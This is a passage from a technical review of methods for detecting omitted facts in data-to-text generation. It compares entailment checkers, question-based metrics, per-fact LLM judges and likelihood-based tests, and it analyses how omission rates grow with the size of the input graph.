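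The full training set has 1.77 million items in six languages: English, Irish, Maltese, Russian, Welsh and Xhosa. A machine translation system translated the English texts into the other five languages, and the researchers filtered out poor translations.

Native speakers of four languages rated 50 texts per language to help evaluate the metric. They answered how many of the input triples they could find in the text, and how much of the text they could find in the triples, on a five-point scale from "none" to "all". The table gives Spearman correlations between the metric and the average human answer. These compare rankings, so a value of 1 means the metric and the average human answer put the texts in the same order.

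| Language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Maltese | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Russian | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Welsh | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Recall is the score that should reflect omissions, and its correlations range from 0.30 for Maltese to 0.81 for Welsh. With only 50 texts per language, some of this variation may be chance.

The human answers also contain errors. One English text about the song "Mermaid" expresses four of five triples, leaving out the preceding song, so its recall is 0.80. The metric estimated 0.75, while the human average was 0.62. For a Russian sentence that correctly places 11 Diagonal Street in South Africa, the metric gave 1.00 and the two annotators averaged 0.12.

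In other cases the metric was clearly wrong. For example, a graph with a single triple gives the population of Ciudad Ayala, a town in Mexico. The text, "1777539 is the population metro in the country", doesn't name the town. The metric still scored its recall at 0.52, compared with a human average of 0.25.

### Labelling each fact as omitted or incorrect

XQDT, the checker by Efimov-Zhang and colleagues, judges each triple separately, as FactSpotter does, but also gives precision and recall. A language model takes the data and the text and outputs a list of triples, each labelled as correct, incorrect, omitted or extra.

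In one example, a graph has five facts about Marie Curie, including that she was born in Warsaw and died in 1934. The text gives her birthplace as Krakow, leaves out her death, and adds that she moved to Paris and that Pierre Curie was her husband. XQDT labels the birthplace as incorrect, the year of death as omitted and the two additions as extra. The other three facts are correct, so precision is 3/6 and recall is 3/5. An entailment test would mark both the birthplace and the year of death as not implied, without distinguishing the error from the omission.

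XQDT can distinguish omissions from incorrect facts because it was trained on examples of each. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also kept the texts and altered the data. To imitate an omission, they added one or more related triples to the graph. To imitate an incorrect fact, they replaced one part of a triple or swapped its subject and object. They checked 180 of the artificial examples by hand and found the intended error in 169.

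Some of the artificial omissions are probably easier to spot than real ones. In one example, the text describes a coffee shop called Clowns, and the added fact is that another establishment, Strada, is not family-friendly. A generator is more likely to leave out one of the facts about Clowns.

The researchers therefore also tested XQDT on KELM, a collection of about 18 million texts that a T5 model wrote from facts in the Wikidata knowledge base. The errors in these texts arose during generation. On 60 pairs of graphs and texts, the version of XQDT built on Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 60.0% for omitted triples and 58.7% for incorrect ones. Both scores were close to 97% on the artificial WebNLG errors. The researchers chose the 60 pairs to include rare relations and a wide range of text quality, so these pairs may be harder than average.

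Of this version's mistakes on KELM, 74% were false alarms and 24% were errors it missed. Only 1.7% were real errors with the wrong label, where it confused omitted and incorrect facts. In a typical false alarm, it flagged a loose paraphrase of the relation "located in the administrative territorial entity". One error it missed was in a text that described the writer Max Frisch as only nominated for a prize that, according to the data, he had received.

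This is the best evidence that a checker can separate omitted facts from distorted ones, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers did the annotation themselves, and they judged labels that the model had already proposed, which may have influenced them. XQDT also counts a triple as omitted when two of its parts are wrong, so an annotator who looks at single entities would label some of its omissions as distortions.

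### Asking questions about the text

Another way to check a fact is to turn it into a question. For *Data-QuestEval*, Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021) trained one model to write questions and another to answer them. To look for omissions, the first model writes questions from the data, and the second tries to answer them from the text. To look for additions, the questions come from the text and the answers from the data.

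This method could in principle separate distortions from omissions. The faulty text gives a wrong answer, "Krakow", to the question of where Marie Curie was born, and no answer to the question of when she died. But Rebuffel and colleagues average the similarity between expected and actual answers into one score, which hides the difference. That score correlated at 0.735 with human ratings of meaning on WebNLG, against 0.514 for BLEU. It also misses an omission if the model generates no question about the missing fact.

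### How the methods compare

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues ran all five methods on the same English data. The first two columns below are Spearman correlations with human judgements of how much of the data each text covers. The first column uses the English texts from the evaluation by Soto Martinez and colleagues, and the second uses single texts from the 2020 WebNLG competition. The last column is the F1 score for finding restaurant descriptions that crowd workers had marked as missing something.

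| Method | About 50 texts | WebNLG 2020 | Restaurants, missing content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment with templates | 0.73 | 0.62 | 77.5% |
| FactSpotter | 0.87 | 0.64 | 44.2% |
| Regression on altered graphs | 0.64 | 0.61 | not reported |
| Data-QuestEval | 0.58 | 0.57 | 20.8% |
| XQDT (Qwen3-8B) | 0.89 | 0.64 | 75.7% |

FactSpotter and XQDT are clearly ahead in the first column, but their lead almost disappears on the much larger WebNLG 2020 set. On the restaurant data, the oldest entailment method does slightly better than XQDT, probably because hand-written templates work well in such a narrow domain. FactSpotter found 98% of the restaurant texts with missing content, but the crowd workers had marked only 28.5% of the texts it flagged. Data-QuestEval flagged too few texts and found only 14.4% of those with missing content.

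The comparison doesn't test whether XQDT separates omissions from distortions. To match the crowd workers' labels, the researchers counted a description as having missing content if XQDT found either an omitted or an incorrect fact. The crowd workers also agreed only moderately about what was missing, which limits how well any method could score.

Results on artificial errors poorly predict these human judgements. A larger version of XQDT, built on Qwen3-14B, did slightly better than the 8B version on the artificial WebNLG errors, but on the texts in the first column its recall correlated less closely with the human answers (0.65, against 0.89 for the smaller model). The researchers suspect that the larger model learned patterns specific to how they constructed the errors.

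*Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation* (Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025) compares 29 methods, but none of the five in the table. It uses 100 texts from WebNLG 2017 and 100 new ones about people and cities, which no model could have seen in training. People rated how well each text represented its triples.

On the WebNLG texts, the average score of three prompted language models correlated best with these ratings, at 0.635. On the new texts, BLEURT, a model trained on human ratings of text quality, correlated best, at 0.733. Most measures of word overlap did poorly on both sets.

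Huidrom and colleagues also replaced the special characters in the triples with spaces. This reduced the prompted models' correlation on the WebNLG texts from 0.635 to 0.367 but made almost no difference on the new texts. They think that the models had seen the WebNLG data in training and that the reformatted triples no longer matched it, so the 0.635 correlation may be inflated.

The study can't establish which of the 29 methods is best at finding omissions, because its human raters gave each text a single mark for overall meaning. A text that leaves out a date can receive the same mark as one that gets the date wrong.

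## Language models as judges of missing content

A general-purpose language model can check a text without special training. Given the data, the text and an instruction, it returns a verdict. Models used this way are called LLM judges. The prompted models in the comparison by Huidrom and colleagues were LLM judges that gave each text one overall score. A judge can instead answer a separate question about each fact, which makes omissions easier to find.

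### One question or several

Suppose a generator receives the three facts about Alan Bean (his date of birth, place of birth and degree) and writes: "Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas, and received a B.S. from the University of Texas at Austin in 1955." The date of birth is missing. The table shows both ways of asking about it.

| Prompt | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Is anything in the data missing from the text? | Yes, the date of birth |
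| Per fact | Does the text say that Bean was born on 15 March 1932? | No |
| Per fact | Does the text say that Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas? | Yes |
| Per fact | Does the text say that Bean received a B.S. from the University of Texas at Austin in 1955? | Yes |

To answer the first question, the judge has to go through the data on its own, look for each fact in the text and keep track of any it can't find. With the per-fact questions, a program goes through the data, and each question specifies the fact to look for. Entailment classifiers also check one fact at a time, but a prompted judge can use the triple directly, without a template. The questions can share one prompt, as long as the judge has to return a verdict on each.

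### Added lines and missing lines

In the simplest form of the whole-text question, a model compares two copies of a document. For the benchmark *AbsenceBench* (June 2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues removed about a tenth of the lines from each document. They gave models both the original and the shortened copy and asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 test items are poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. Answers are scored by F1, so a model can't do well by copying out the whole original.

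The table gives the scores of some of the 14 models, in percent. "Reasoning" means that the model wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Released | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | April 2025 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | February 2025 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 |
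| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Fu and colleagues then inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored close to 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between finding insertions and finding deletions, because a line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem or in code, while the deleted lines were ordinary.

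The researchers explain this difficulty by how attention works. Models use attention to draw on earlier parts of their input, and a deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder containing the words "missing line". The average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick rose from 47.5 to 65.8. The mean relative gain was 41.9% with this placeholder, and 35.7% when averaged across it and a second placeholder, a row of underscores.

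The result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. A placeholder also shows where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help any reader. Placeholders aren't a practical remedy, because anyone who could insert one would already know what was missing.

These scores are old for this field, and few newer ones are available. In June 2026 the benchmark's website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14 models. A score aggregator, Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, lists a higher average of 81.1 from May 2026, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in a pipeline whose label mentions code. A short program can solve the benchmark by comparing lines, so the pipeline's near-perfect scores on poems and numbers may come more from a program than from the model's reading.

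Omissions are also harder to find in AbsenceBench than in data-to-text generation in one respect, because its documents are longer. They average 2,700 tokens, while a WebNLG graph has at most seven triples, and the models did worse on longer poems. But AbsenceBench is easier in another respect, because the lines that remain in a document are exact copies, whereas a generated text rewords its input and a judge also has to recognise paraphrases.

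### Reviewing a list of answers

The same imbalance appears with much shorter material. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (August 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues asked models to correct lists of words that share a given meaning. The correct lists came from WordNet, a database of English synonyms. The researchers left some lists intact, added two wrong words to others, and removed two right words from the rest.

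Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from September 2024, caught 71% of the added words but only 10% of the missing ones. The largest model in the same family, with 72 billion parameters, caught 86% and 38%, but it also suggested more than five missing words, on average, for lists that were already complete. Some of these suggestions may have been real synonyms that WordNet lacks, but the model found omissions at least partly by suggesting many words.

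Finding a missing synonym is harder than finding a missing fact, because the reviewer has to think of the word. A second version of the test gave the reviewer 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a list of the words that supposedly satisfied the rule. This is closer to checking a text against a graph, because any missing answer was among the 15 words.

Here the reviewer was GPT-5.1, from November 2025. It caught 94% of the wrongly included words and 64% of the missing ones, but it also proposed removals from 64% of the correct lists and additions to 54% of them. After subtracting these false alarms, Chen and colleagues put its detection at 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the second figure is not clearly different from zero.

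The study also compared separate questions with a single request. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 reached an F1 of 0.93 when it judged one word at a time against the rule, and 0.67 when it had to list all the matching words at once. With reasoning on, it scored 0.98 on both, probably because it could then apply the rule to each word before answering.

This weakens the case for separate questions when the list is short and the model can reason. A WebNLG graph is also a short list, so a current reasoning model might do nearly as well with a single question about the whole text. But Chen and colleagues tested reasoning only for writing lists, not for finding what was missing from someone else's list.

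### The value of a verdict on each fact

A more direct comparison comes from medicine, where AI programs draft notes of consultations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues built pairs of notes that differ by one fact. One note in each pair includes every fact on a checked list from the consultation. The other omits one of those facts, such as an allergy to an antibiotic, or contains an added or altered one.

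A judge scored both notes without knowing which was flawed. The researchers measured how often the flawed note received the lower score, counting a tie as half, so random guessing would give 0.5. Four of their prompts asked a GPT model whether a note was both accurate and complete. These prompts scored 0.79 to 0.94 when content was added or altered, but only 0.54 to 0.63 when it was omitted.

Outside an experiment, a judge must decide whether to flag a note without a complete note to compare it with. With one of the four prompts, the judge flagged 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes. Rewording the prompt or taking several votes did not solve this.

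For the per-fact method, a model extracted about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. The judge then marked each fact as present in or absent from the note. The table compares this method with the whole-note question on the same 131 omission pairs.

| Task for the judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Score the whole note | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Score the whole note, with a list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 | 0.699 |
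| Mark each fact as present or absent | 0.786 | not reported |

Without reasoning, adding the list raised the score by 0.064, about a third of the total improvement. The rest came from asking for a verdict on each fact. The estimate is rough because the 0.634 comes from a single run, but it suggests that a prompt should require the judge to give a verdict on each triple rather than only list the triples.

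Reasoning helped the whole-note judge less than it helped GPT-5.1 with the 15 words. This is probably because a consultation is long, and deciding whether a note conveys a symptom is harder than spotting a double letter.

Averaging the verdicts loses most of the benefit. In a slightly more elaborate version of the method, the average share of facts marked present was 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission, too small a difference to separate them well. Fox and colleagues instead flagged a note if any fact graded as critical was marked absent. Using the same verdicts, this rule caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.1% of the complete notes. A threshold on the average caught only 7.6% at the same false alarm rate. In a graph of seven triples, one omission lowers the average by a seventh, which is much easier to detect, but the average still doesn't identify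 the missing triple.

A model can judge each fact separately within a single call. An automatic prompt optimiser, which rewrites a prompt and keeps versions that score better, produced an instruction to list the facts and then check each one. With reasoning on, this single prompt flagged 36.9% of all notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. The per-fact rule flagged 24.6% and 2.7% of the same notes, respectively, at about ten times the cost. However, the single prompt returned only a score, while the per-fact method named the missing fact.

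These results are somewhat circular, because the researchers built the test by extracting facts and checking each one, and the judge that performed best works the same way. A cruder per-fact method with different prompts and a different fact-extraction model scored 0.801 on the same pairs, so shared prompts probably do not explain the whole advantage. Both methods still missed most notes with an omission. On 261 notes from commercial products, the per-fact rule flagged 51.7% of those with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which reviewers found no error.

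Of two weaknesses in the method, only one carries over to data-to-text generation. The per-fact rule caught none of the 57 omissions in which the fact was still stated elsewhere in the note. A doctor may need an examination result under the right heading, but a WebNLG text that states a fact anywhere has expressed it, so these cases would not be omissions. The weakness that carries over is that checking only the input facts can't reveal additions, and the method scored only 0.66 for added or altered content.

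### Where the list of facts comes from

A language model that checks clinical notes for omissions needs a list of facts to check against, and the list can easily be too long. The cruder method in the study by Fox and colleagues extracted about 62 facts per consultation and flagged a note if even one was missing. It flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because even a good note leaves out many details of the conversation.

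A WebNLG graph already lists the facts as triples, and the task requires the text to express all of them, so nobody has to extract the facts or grade their importance. Any triple that a judge correctly marks "absent" is an omission. In October 2026, researchers validated judges that check one triple at a time on WebNLG.

When a generator has to select from its input, as with the football statistics, someone must still decide which facts belong in the text. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, published in November 2026, learned this selection from earlier human decisions. Their system checks AI-written summaries of hospital stays in three steps:

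1. A model learns which sentences from patients' records tend to be reflected in the summaries that clinicians wrote. The training and test data cover 5,000 hospital stays, and GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, labelled the sentences.
2. For a new patient, the model ranks the sentences in the record and keeps the top 100.
3. An LLM judge checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of these. The system reports the uncovered ones as possible omissions.

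Two clinicians reviewed the system's ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them considered 141 of the 250 candidates (56%) meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71 (28%). When GPT-5 mini judged the importance of the sentences instead, the corresponding figures were 83 and 17. The learned ranking therefore seems to produce better candidates, but the clinicians often disagreed about what a summary needs.

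The review measured only whether reported omissions were real. Nobody read the full records to count any omissions the system missed. The clinicians also saw an AI-written explanation with each candidate, which may have influenced them.

The same approach could work for any data-to-text task with a large archive of human-written texts. For example, past football reports and the matching statistics could show which figures reporters usually include. But a model trained this way would also learn the writers' habits. If the writers regularly left out an important fact, the model would treat it as unimportant and not flag it as missing.

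### Changing a fact and measuring the effect

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, November 2026) changes one fact in the source and measures how much less likely the existing text becomes under a language model, rather than asking the model a question. In one example, a meeting transcript says that "nearly three quarters" of primary schools were doing well, and this is changed to "two thirds". The probability should fall more for a summary that repeats "nearly three quarters", which now conflicts with the source, than for one that says only "a large share".

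The calculation uses a language model's probability for each token of the text, given the source and the preceding tokens. For a text of T tokens:

- L(text | source) = (1/T) × the sum over all tokens of log p(token | source, earlier tokens)
- Δ = L(text | original source) − L(text | altered source)

The model only assigns probabilities to the existing text, once with each version of the source. A large Δ suggests that the text expresses the fact, and a Δ near zero suggests an omission. The researchers average Δ over up to three replacements, such as "two thirds", "one half" and "one third", so that the result depends less on any one of them.

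The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with one summary in each pair including a fact and the other omitting it. Results are given as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AUROC of 0.8 means that, 80% of the time, the method gives a higher omission score to a randomly chosen summary that omits its fact than to a randomly chosen summary that includes its fact.

| Scoring model | Released | One replacement | Average of up to three | Replacement from another example | One replacement, adjusted for paraphrase |
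|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2023 | 0.779 | 0.825 | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 0.756 | 0.802 | 0.553 | 0.594 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.543 | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2024 | 0.764 | 0.814 | 0.533 | 0.624 |

With up to three replacements, the AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825, compared with 0.640 for the best competing method, an entailment classifier. Replacements taken from other examples barely beat chance, so the score depends on changing the right fact. Deleting the fact worked about as well as one replacement, at 0.731 to 0.787.

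The last column is less encouraging because a text can become less likely when the source's wording changes, even if its meaning doesn't. In one example, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source affected the summary with the fact more than the one without it, as it should. But changing "simple" to "straightforward", which keeps the meaning, affected the summary without the fact more.

 

To correct for this, Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the average effect of rewordings that keep the meaning from the effect of changing the fact. The AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. These figures use one replacement and the 76 pairs with a usable paraphrase, so the closest comparison is the 0.713 to 0.779 in the "One replacement" column. Much of the original signal therefore seems to come from shared wording.

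Many of the test pairs also contain an unusual kind of omission, in which the summary "without" the fact replaces it with something vaguer, such as "several years" for "six years" or "lighter alloy" for "titanium". An automatic check found construction defects in 12 of the 80 pairs, but excluding them hardly changed the results.

The researchers did not try the method on graphs, but it would be easy to apply. To test whether a text mentions Alan Bean's birthplace, a program could replace "Wheeler" with "Houston" in the birthplace triple and score the text again. Sensitivity to wording may matter less for names and dates, which texts often copy from the graph. But repeated entities would be a problem. In the graph about Nurhan Atasoy, Istanbul is both Atasoy's residence and the subject of the triple about population density. If the program changed only the residence, "Istanbul" would still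 be in the input, and the text's likelihood might hardly change even if the text said where Atasoy lives.

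## How omission rates change with the size of the input

A generator has more chances to leave out a fact when it has more facts to express, so omissions should become more common as graphs grow, even if the risk for each fact stays the same. In October 2026, Priyanka and colleagues published counts of missing triples for six systems and every graph size in WebNLG. In their fine-tuned systems, the risk for each fact also rises with graph size.

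### Six systems and two judges

The researchers fine-tuned two of the systems, meaning they trained existing models further on graphs and their texts. One was T5-large, a long-standing baseline for this task. The other was T5-Gemma2, a much newer encoder-decoder, for which they trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA).

The other four systems (GPT-5 mini, Gemma-4-31B, Granite-4.2-30B and Nemotron-3-Ultra) received only a prompt. It told them to combine all the triples into a coherent paragraph and gave three examples from the training data with graphs similar to the input graph. The researchers turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum, so the results may understate what these models can do.

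Two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, answered the question "Does the text describe the information present in this triple?" for each triple in the graph. The table shows the average percentage of triples for which each model answered no, with DeepSeek's figure first.

| System | WebNLG 2017 | WebNLG 2020 | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large (fine-tuned) | 4.4 / 3.5 | 5.2 / 4.4 | 4.9 / 3.7 |
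| T5-Gemma2 (fine-tuned) | 4.6 / 3.7 | 6.4 / 5.5 | 8.8 / 8.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.8 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.3 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 1.1 / 0.7 | 1.1 / 0.8 | 1.3 / 0.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 0.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0.9 / 0.4 | 1.2 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.6 |

On all three collections and under both judges, the fine-tuned systems omitted several times as many triples as the prompted ones. The collections are not independent tests, however, because DART includes the WebNLG 2017 data and WebNLG 2020 extends that data. BLEU again ranks the systems differently. On WebNLG 2017, T5-large scored highest of the six, at 58.6, and the prompted models scored between 51.9 and 55.5.

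These results do not show that fine-tuning causes omissions, because the three prompted models of known size have at least 30 billion parameters, far more than T5-large, and the prompt explicitly asked for all the triples. The T5-Gemma2 results suggest that using a newer model is not enough to prevent omissions.

### Checking the judges by hand

One researcher read the texts that T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra generated for the same 110 WebNLG 2017 graphs and recorded every omitted triple. A second researcher then reviewed the disputed cases and made the final decisions.

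| System | Texts with an omission | DeepSeek: flagged / correct | GLM: flagged / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 11 | 16 / 10 | 13 / 9 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 1 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

One judge found 10 of the 11 T5-large texts with omissions and the other found 9, and both named the same missing triples as the annotator. The other triples they flagged for T5-large were expressed wrongly or without some qualifying detail. As with the entailment tests, a judge's "no" can therefore mean a distorted fact as well as an omitted one.

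This check is small and used only one annotator. It is also not fully independent, because the second researcher could see the judges' explanations, which may have made the final labels more favourable to the judges. The check does not count omissions that both the annotator and the judges missed, so Priyanka and colleagues treat the judges' recall as an upper bound. The Nemotron texts had only one omission, so the check provides almost no evidence of how well the judges find omissions by prompted models.

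### Missing triples by graph size

The next table gives the percentage of WebNLG 2017 texts in which a judge found at least one triple missing, again with DeepSeek's figure first. The last column is the average over all graphs.

| System | 1 triple | 2 triples | 3 triples | 4 triples | 5 triples | 6 or 7 triples | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 0.9 / 0.4 | 5.4 / 3.4 | 13.2 / 12.4 | 22.3 / 17.1 | 34.3 / 29.8 | 28.9 / 28.9 | 13.9 / 11.6 |
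| T5-Gemma2 | 0.7 / 0.9 | 4.9 / 4.0 | 14.0 / 11.1 | 20.1 / 14.3 | 35.5 / 29.8 | 40.0 / 31.1 | 13.9 / 11.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.0 / 1.4 | 2.8 / 1.8 | 3.6 / 1.4 | 6.4 / 2.3 | 2.2 / 0.0 | 2.6 / 1.2 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.4 / 0.4 | 2.3 / 1.1 | 5.2 / 3.9 | 4.4 / 2.8 | 6.0 / 2.6 | 8.9 / 4.4 | 3.5 / 2.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2 / 0.0 | 2.0 / 0.6 | 2.6 / 1.0 | 3.3 / 2.2 | 5.3 / 1.5 | 2.2 / 0.0 | 2.4 / 1.0 |
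| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.4 / 1.1 | 4.1 / 1.3 | 4.7 / 3.6 | 6.8 / 1.1 | 6.7 / 0.0 | 3.2 / 1.3 |
| Number of graphs | 454 | 349 | 386 | 363 | 265 | 45 | 1,862 |

Under DeepSeek, the omission rate rises from 0.9% at one triple to 34.3% at five for T5-large, and from 0.0% to 6.4% for Gemma-4-31B. T5-large's lower rate at six or seven triples is unreliable because it comes from only 45 graphs.

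The judges agree fairly well about the fine-tuned systems. At five triples, GLM flagged 29.8% of the T5-large texts, 12 fewer texts than DeepSeek. GLM flagged 2.3% of the Gemma-4-31B texts, or about six, while DeepSeek flagged 17. GLM's figures for the prompted models also rise much less steadily with graph size.

All of these shares include false alarms. In the hand-checked sample, 11 of the T5-large texts had an omission, but DeepSeek flagged 16. If that ratio holds for the whole test set, T5-large omitted a triple in roughly 10% of its texts, not 13.9%.

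### More opportunities or a higher risk for each triple

Suppose that a generator omits each triple independently with probability p. The chance that a text about n triples lacks at least one of them is

- share of texts with an omission = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For T5-large, the one-triple graphs give p = 0.9%. At five triples the formula predicts 1 − 0.991^5, which is 4.4%. The observed share is 34.3%, nearly eight times as high. Solving the formula for p gives

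- p = 1 − (1 − 0.343)^(1/5) = 8.1%

The same calculation for each graph size gives the following risks per triple, in percent.

| Triples | T5-large, DeepSeek | T5-large, GLM | Gemma-4-31B, DeepSeek | Gemma-4-31B, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

For T5-large, the risk of omitting any given triple increases with each step in input size, so the larger number of triples does not fully explain the rise in the omission rate. If omissions tend to occur together in the same texts, the true risks are higher than these estimates, because each flagged text would lack several triples.

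One-triple graphs are a somewhat unfair starting point because a text that omits its only fact has no content left, so omissions are bound to be rare. If we start from two-triple graphs instead, the formula predicts 13.0% at five triples, still far below 34.3%. False alarms don't fully explain the gap either. If only 11 in 16 of the flags at five triples correspond to omissions, the share falls to 23.6% and the risk per triple to 5.2%, which is still about twice the uncorrected figure for two triples.

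By contrast, Gemma-4-31B's omission risk per triple stays close to 1% with DeepSeek as the judge, and at or below 0.7% with GLM, for inputs of two or more triples. The larger number of triples is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the rise in its omissions. Some of that rise may be judge error, because the judge also has more chances to make a mistake on larger inputs. A judge that wrongly answers "no" for 1% of triples would flag 4.9% of five-triple texts that omit nothing.

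Omissions by the fine-tuned systems also increase faster than their other errors as the input grows. In a separate test, the judges looked for unsupported facts, wrong names or values, and wrong relations. DeepSeek found at least one of these errors in 12.6% of the T5-large texts about two triples and 30.9% of those about five. By the same formula, the risk of these errors per triple barely changes, from 6.5% to 7.1%, while the risk of omission becomes three times as high. For T5-Gemma2, the risk of these errors per triple rises from 7.6% to 9.7%, and the risk of omission from 2.5% to 8.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the questions about other errors covered the whole text at once, and a judge may overlook more in a longer text.

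### Larger graphs also differ in content

Size may not be the only cause of the rise, because a graph of five triples can also be less like the training data. About half of the WebNLG 2017 test set comes from subject areas that are not in the training data. That half contains 159 distinct relations, 108 of which never occur in the training or development data (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017, *The WebNLG Challenge*). Faille and colleagues found that BART made more omissions on unseen data. The figures by graph size combine both halves of the test set, so part of the rise could come from differences in the share of graphs from unseen subject areas at each size.

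Even familiar relations can occur in unfamiliar combinations, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with graph size. Large graphs are also less common in WebNLG. Of the 25,298 data-text pairs that Gardent and colleagues describe, 11,111 have one or two triples and 6,015 have five to seven.

Xu, Titov and Lapata (2023), in *Compositional Generalization for Data-to-Text Generation*, tested the effect of such combinations by restricting the training data of a smaller model, T5-base. They then used Dušek and Kasner's entailment method to find the share of texts without omissions or additions. The test graphs came from familiar subject areas.

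| Training data | Examples | Texts without detected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only graphs of one or two triples | 7,712 | 43.9% |
| All sizes, one example for each combination of relations | 2,203 | 78.4% |
| All sizes, all examples | 18,101 | 78.3% |

The model did as well with 2,203 varied examples as with 18,101, but much worse with 7,712 small graphs. Including larger graphs evidently mattered more than having many examples.

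The researchers also rated the texts for 30 graphs of five or more triples, giving 0 for bad omissions and 2 for good coverage. The model trained on small graphs averaged 0.13. They illustrate the omissions with a graph of six triples about the Acharya Institute of Technology in Bangalore. The text gives the institute's country and campus address, but leaves out its president, its founding date and the university it is affiliated with.

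Splitting the input helped considerably. When a program divided each graph into random groups of triples and the model wrote a sentence for each group, the average rating rose to 1.17. When the program instead grouped relations that tend to occur together in the training texts, the rating rose to 1.67. The model could therefore express many of these facts when it received fewer at a time. This fits the idea that unfamiliar combinations cause omissions, but a simpler explanation is that the model learned to write short texts because it had only seen small graphs, and most of its outputs were single sentences.

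T5-large saw graphs of every size in training, so its problem in the October 2026 study should be milder than this. Separating the effect of size from that of content would require graphs that differ only in size. For example, a study could add triples one at a time to the same graph and check whether the original facts disappear from the output.

### Graph size and prompted models

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) prompted nine open-weight models to write texts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian from graphs of one to nine triples. The graphs were based on Czech and Slovak local knowledge, and some of the facts were true while others were deliberately false or fictional. Judges scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, which covers omissions together with other errors.

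| Generator | Judge | 1 triple | 2–3 triples | 4–9 triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 | 4.95 | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.95 | 4.75 | 4.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.92 | 4.64 | 4.52 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Kimi K3 | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.12 |

For the two stronger generators, graph size matters when DeepSeek V4 Pro is the judge but not when Kimi K3 is. Kimi K3 is the more credible judge because its agreement with human scores on 108 held-out texts was 0.71 (weighted kappa), compared with 0.35 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This supports the view that large prompted models cope well with graphs of this size. The decline for Qwen3 1.7B appears under both judges.

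Kimi K3 also listed the kinds of error in each text, and marked missing facts in at most 0.5% of texts by the two largest models and in 7% to 10% of texts by the three smallest. Small prompted models can therefore omit facts about as often as the fine-tuned systems, which is another reason not to attribute the difference in the October 2026 study to fine-tuning. The small models' rates are probably high partly because these models mostly failed in Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

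### The errors that remain

The prompted models omit little, but their texts still contain errors. In the 110 hand-checked pairs, Priyanka and colleagues found wrong or unsupported content in 14 of the T5-large texts and 9 of the Nemotron-3-Ultra texts. This difference could be due to chance.

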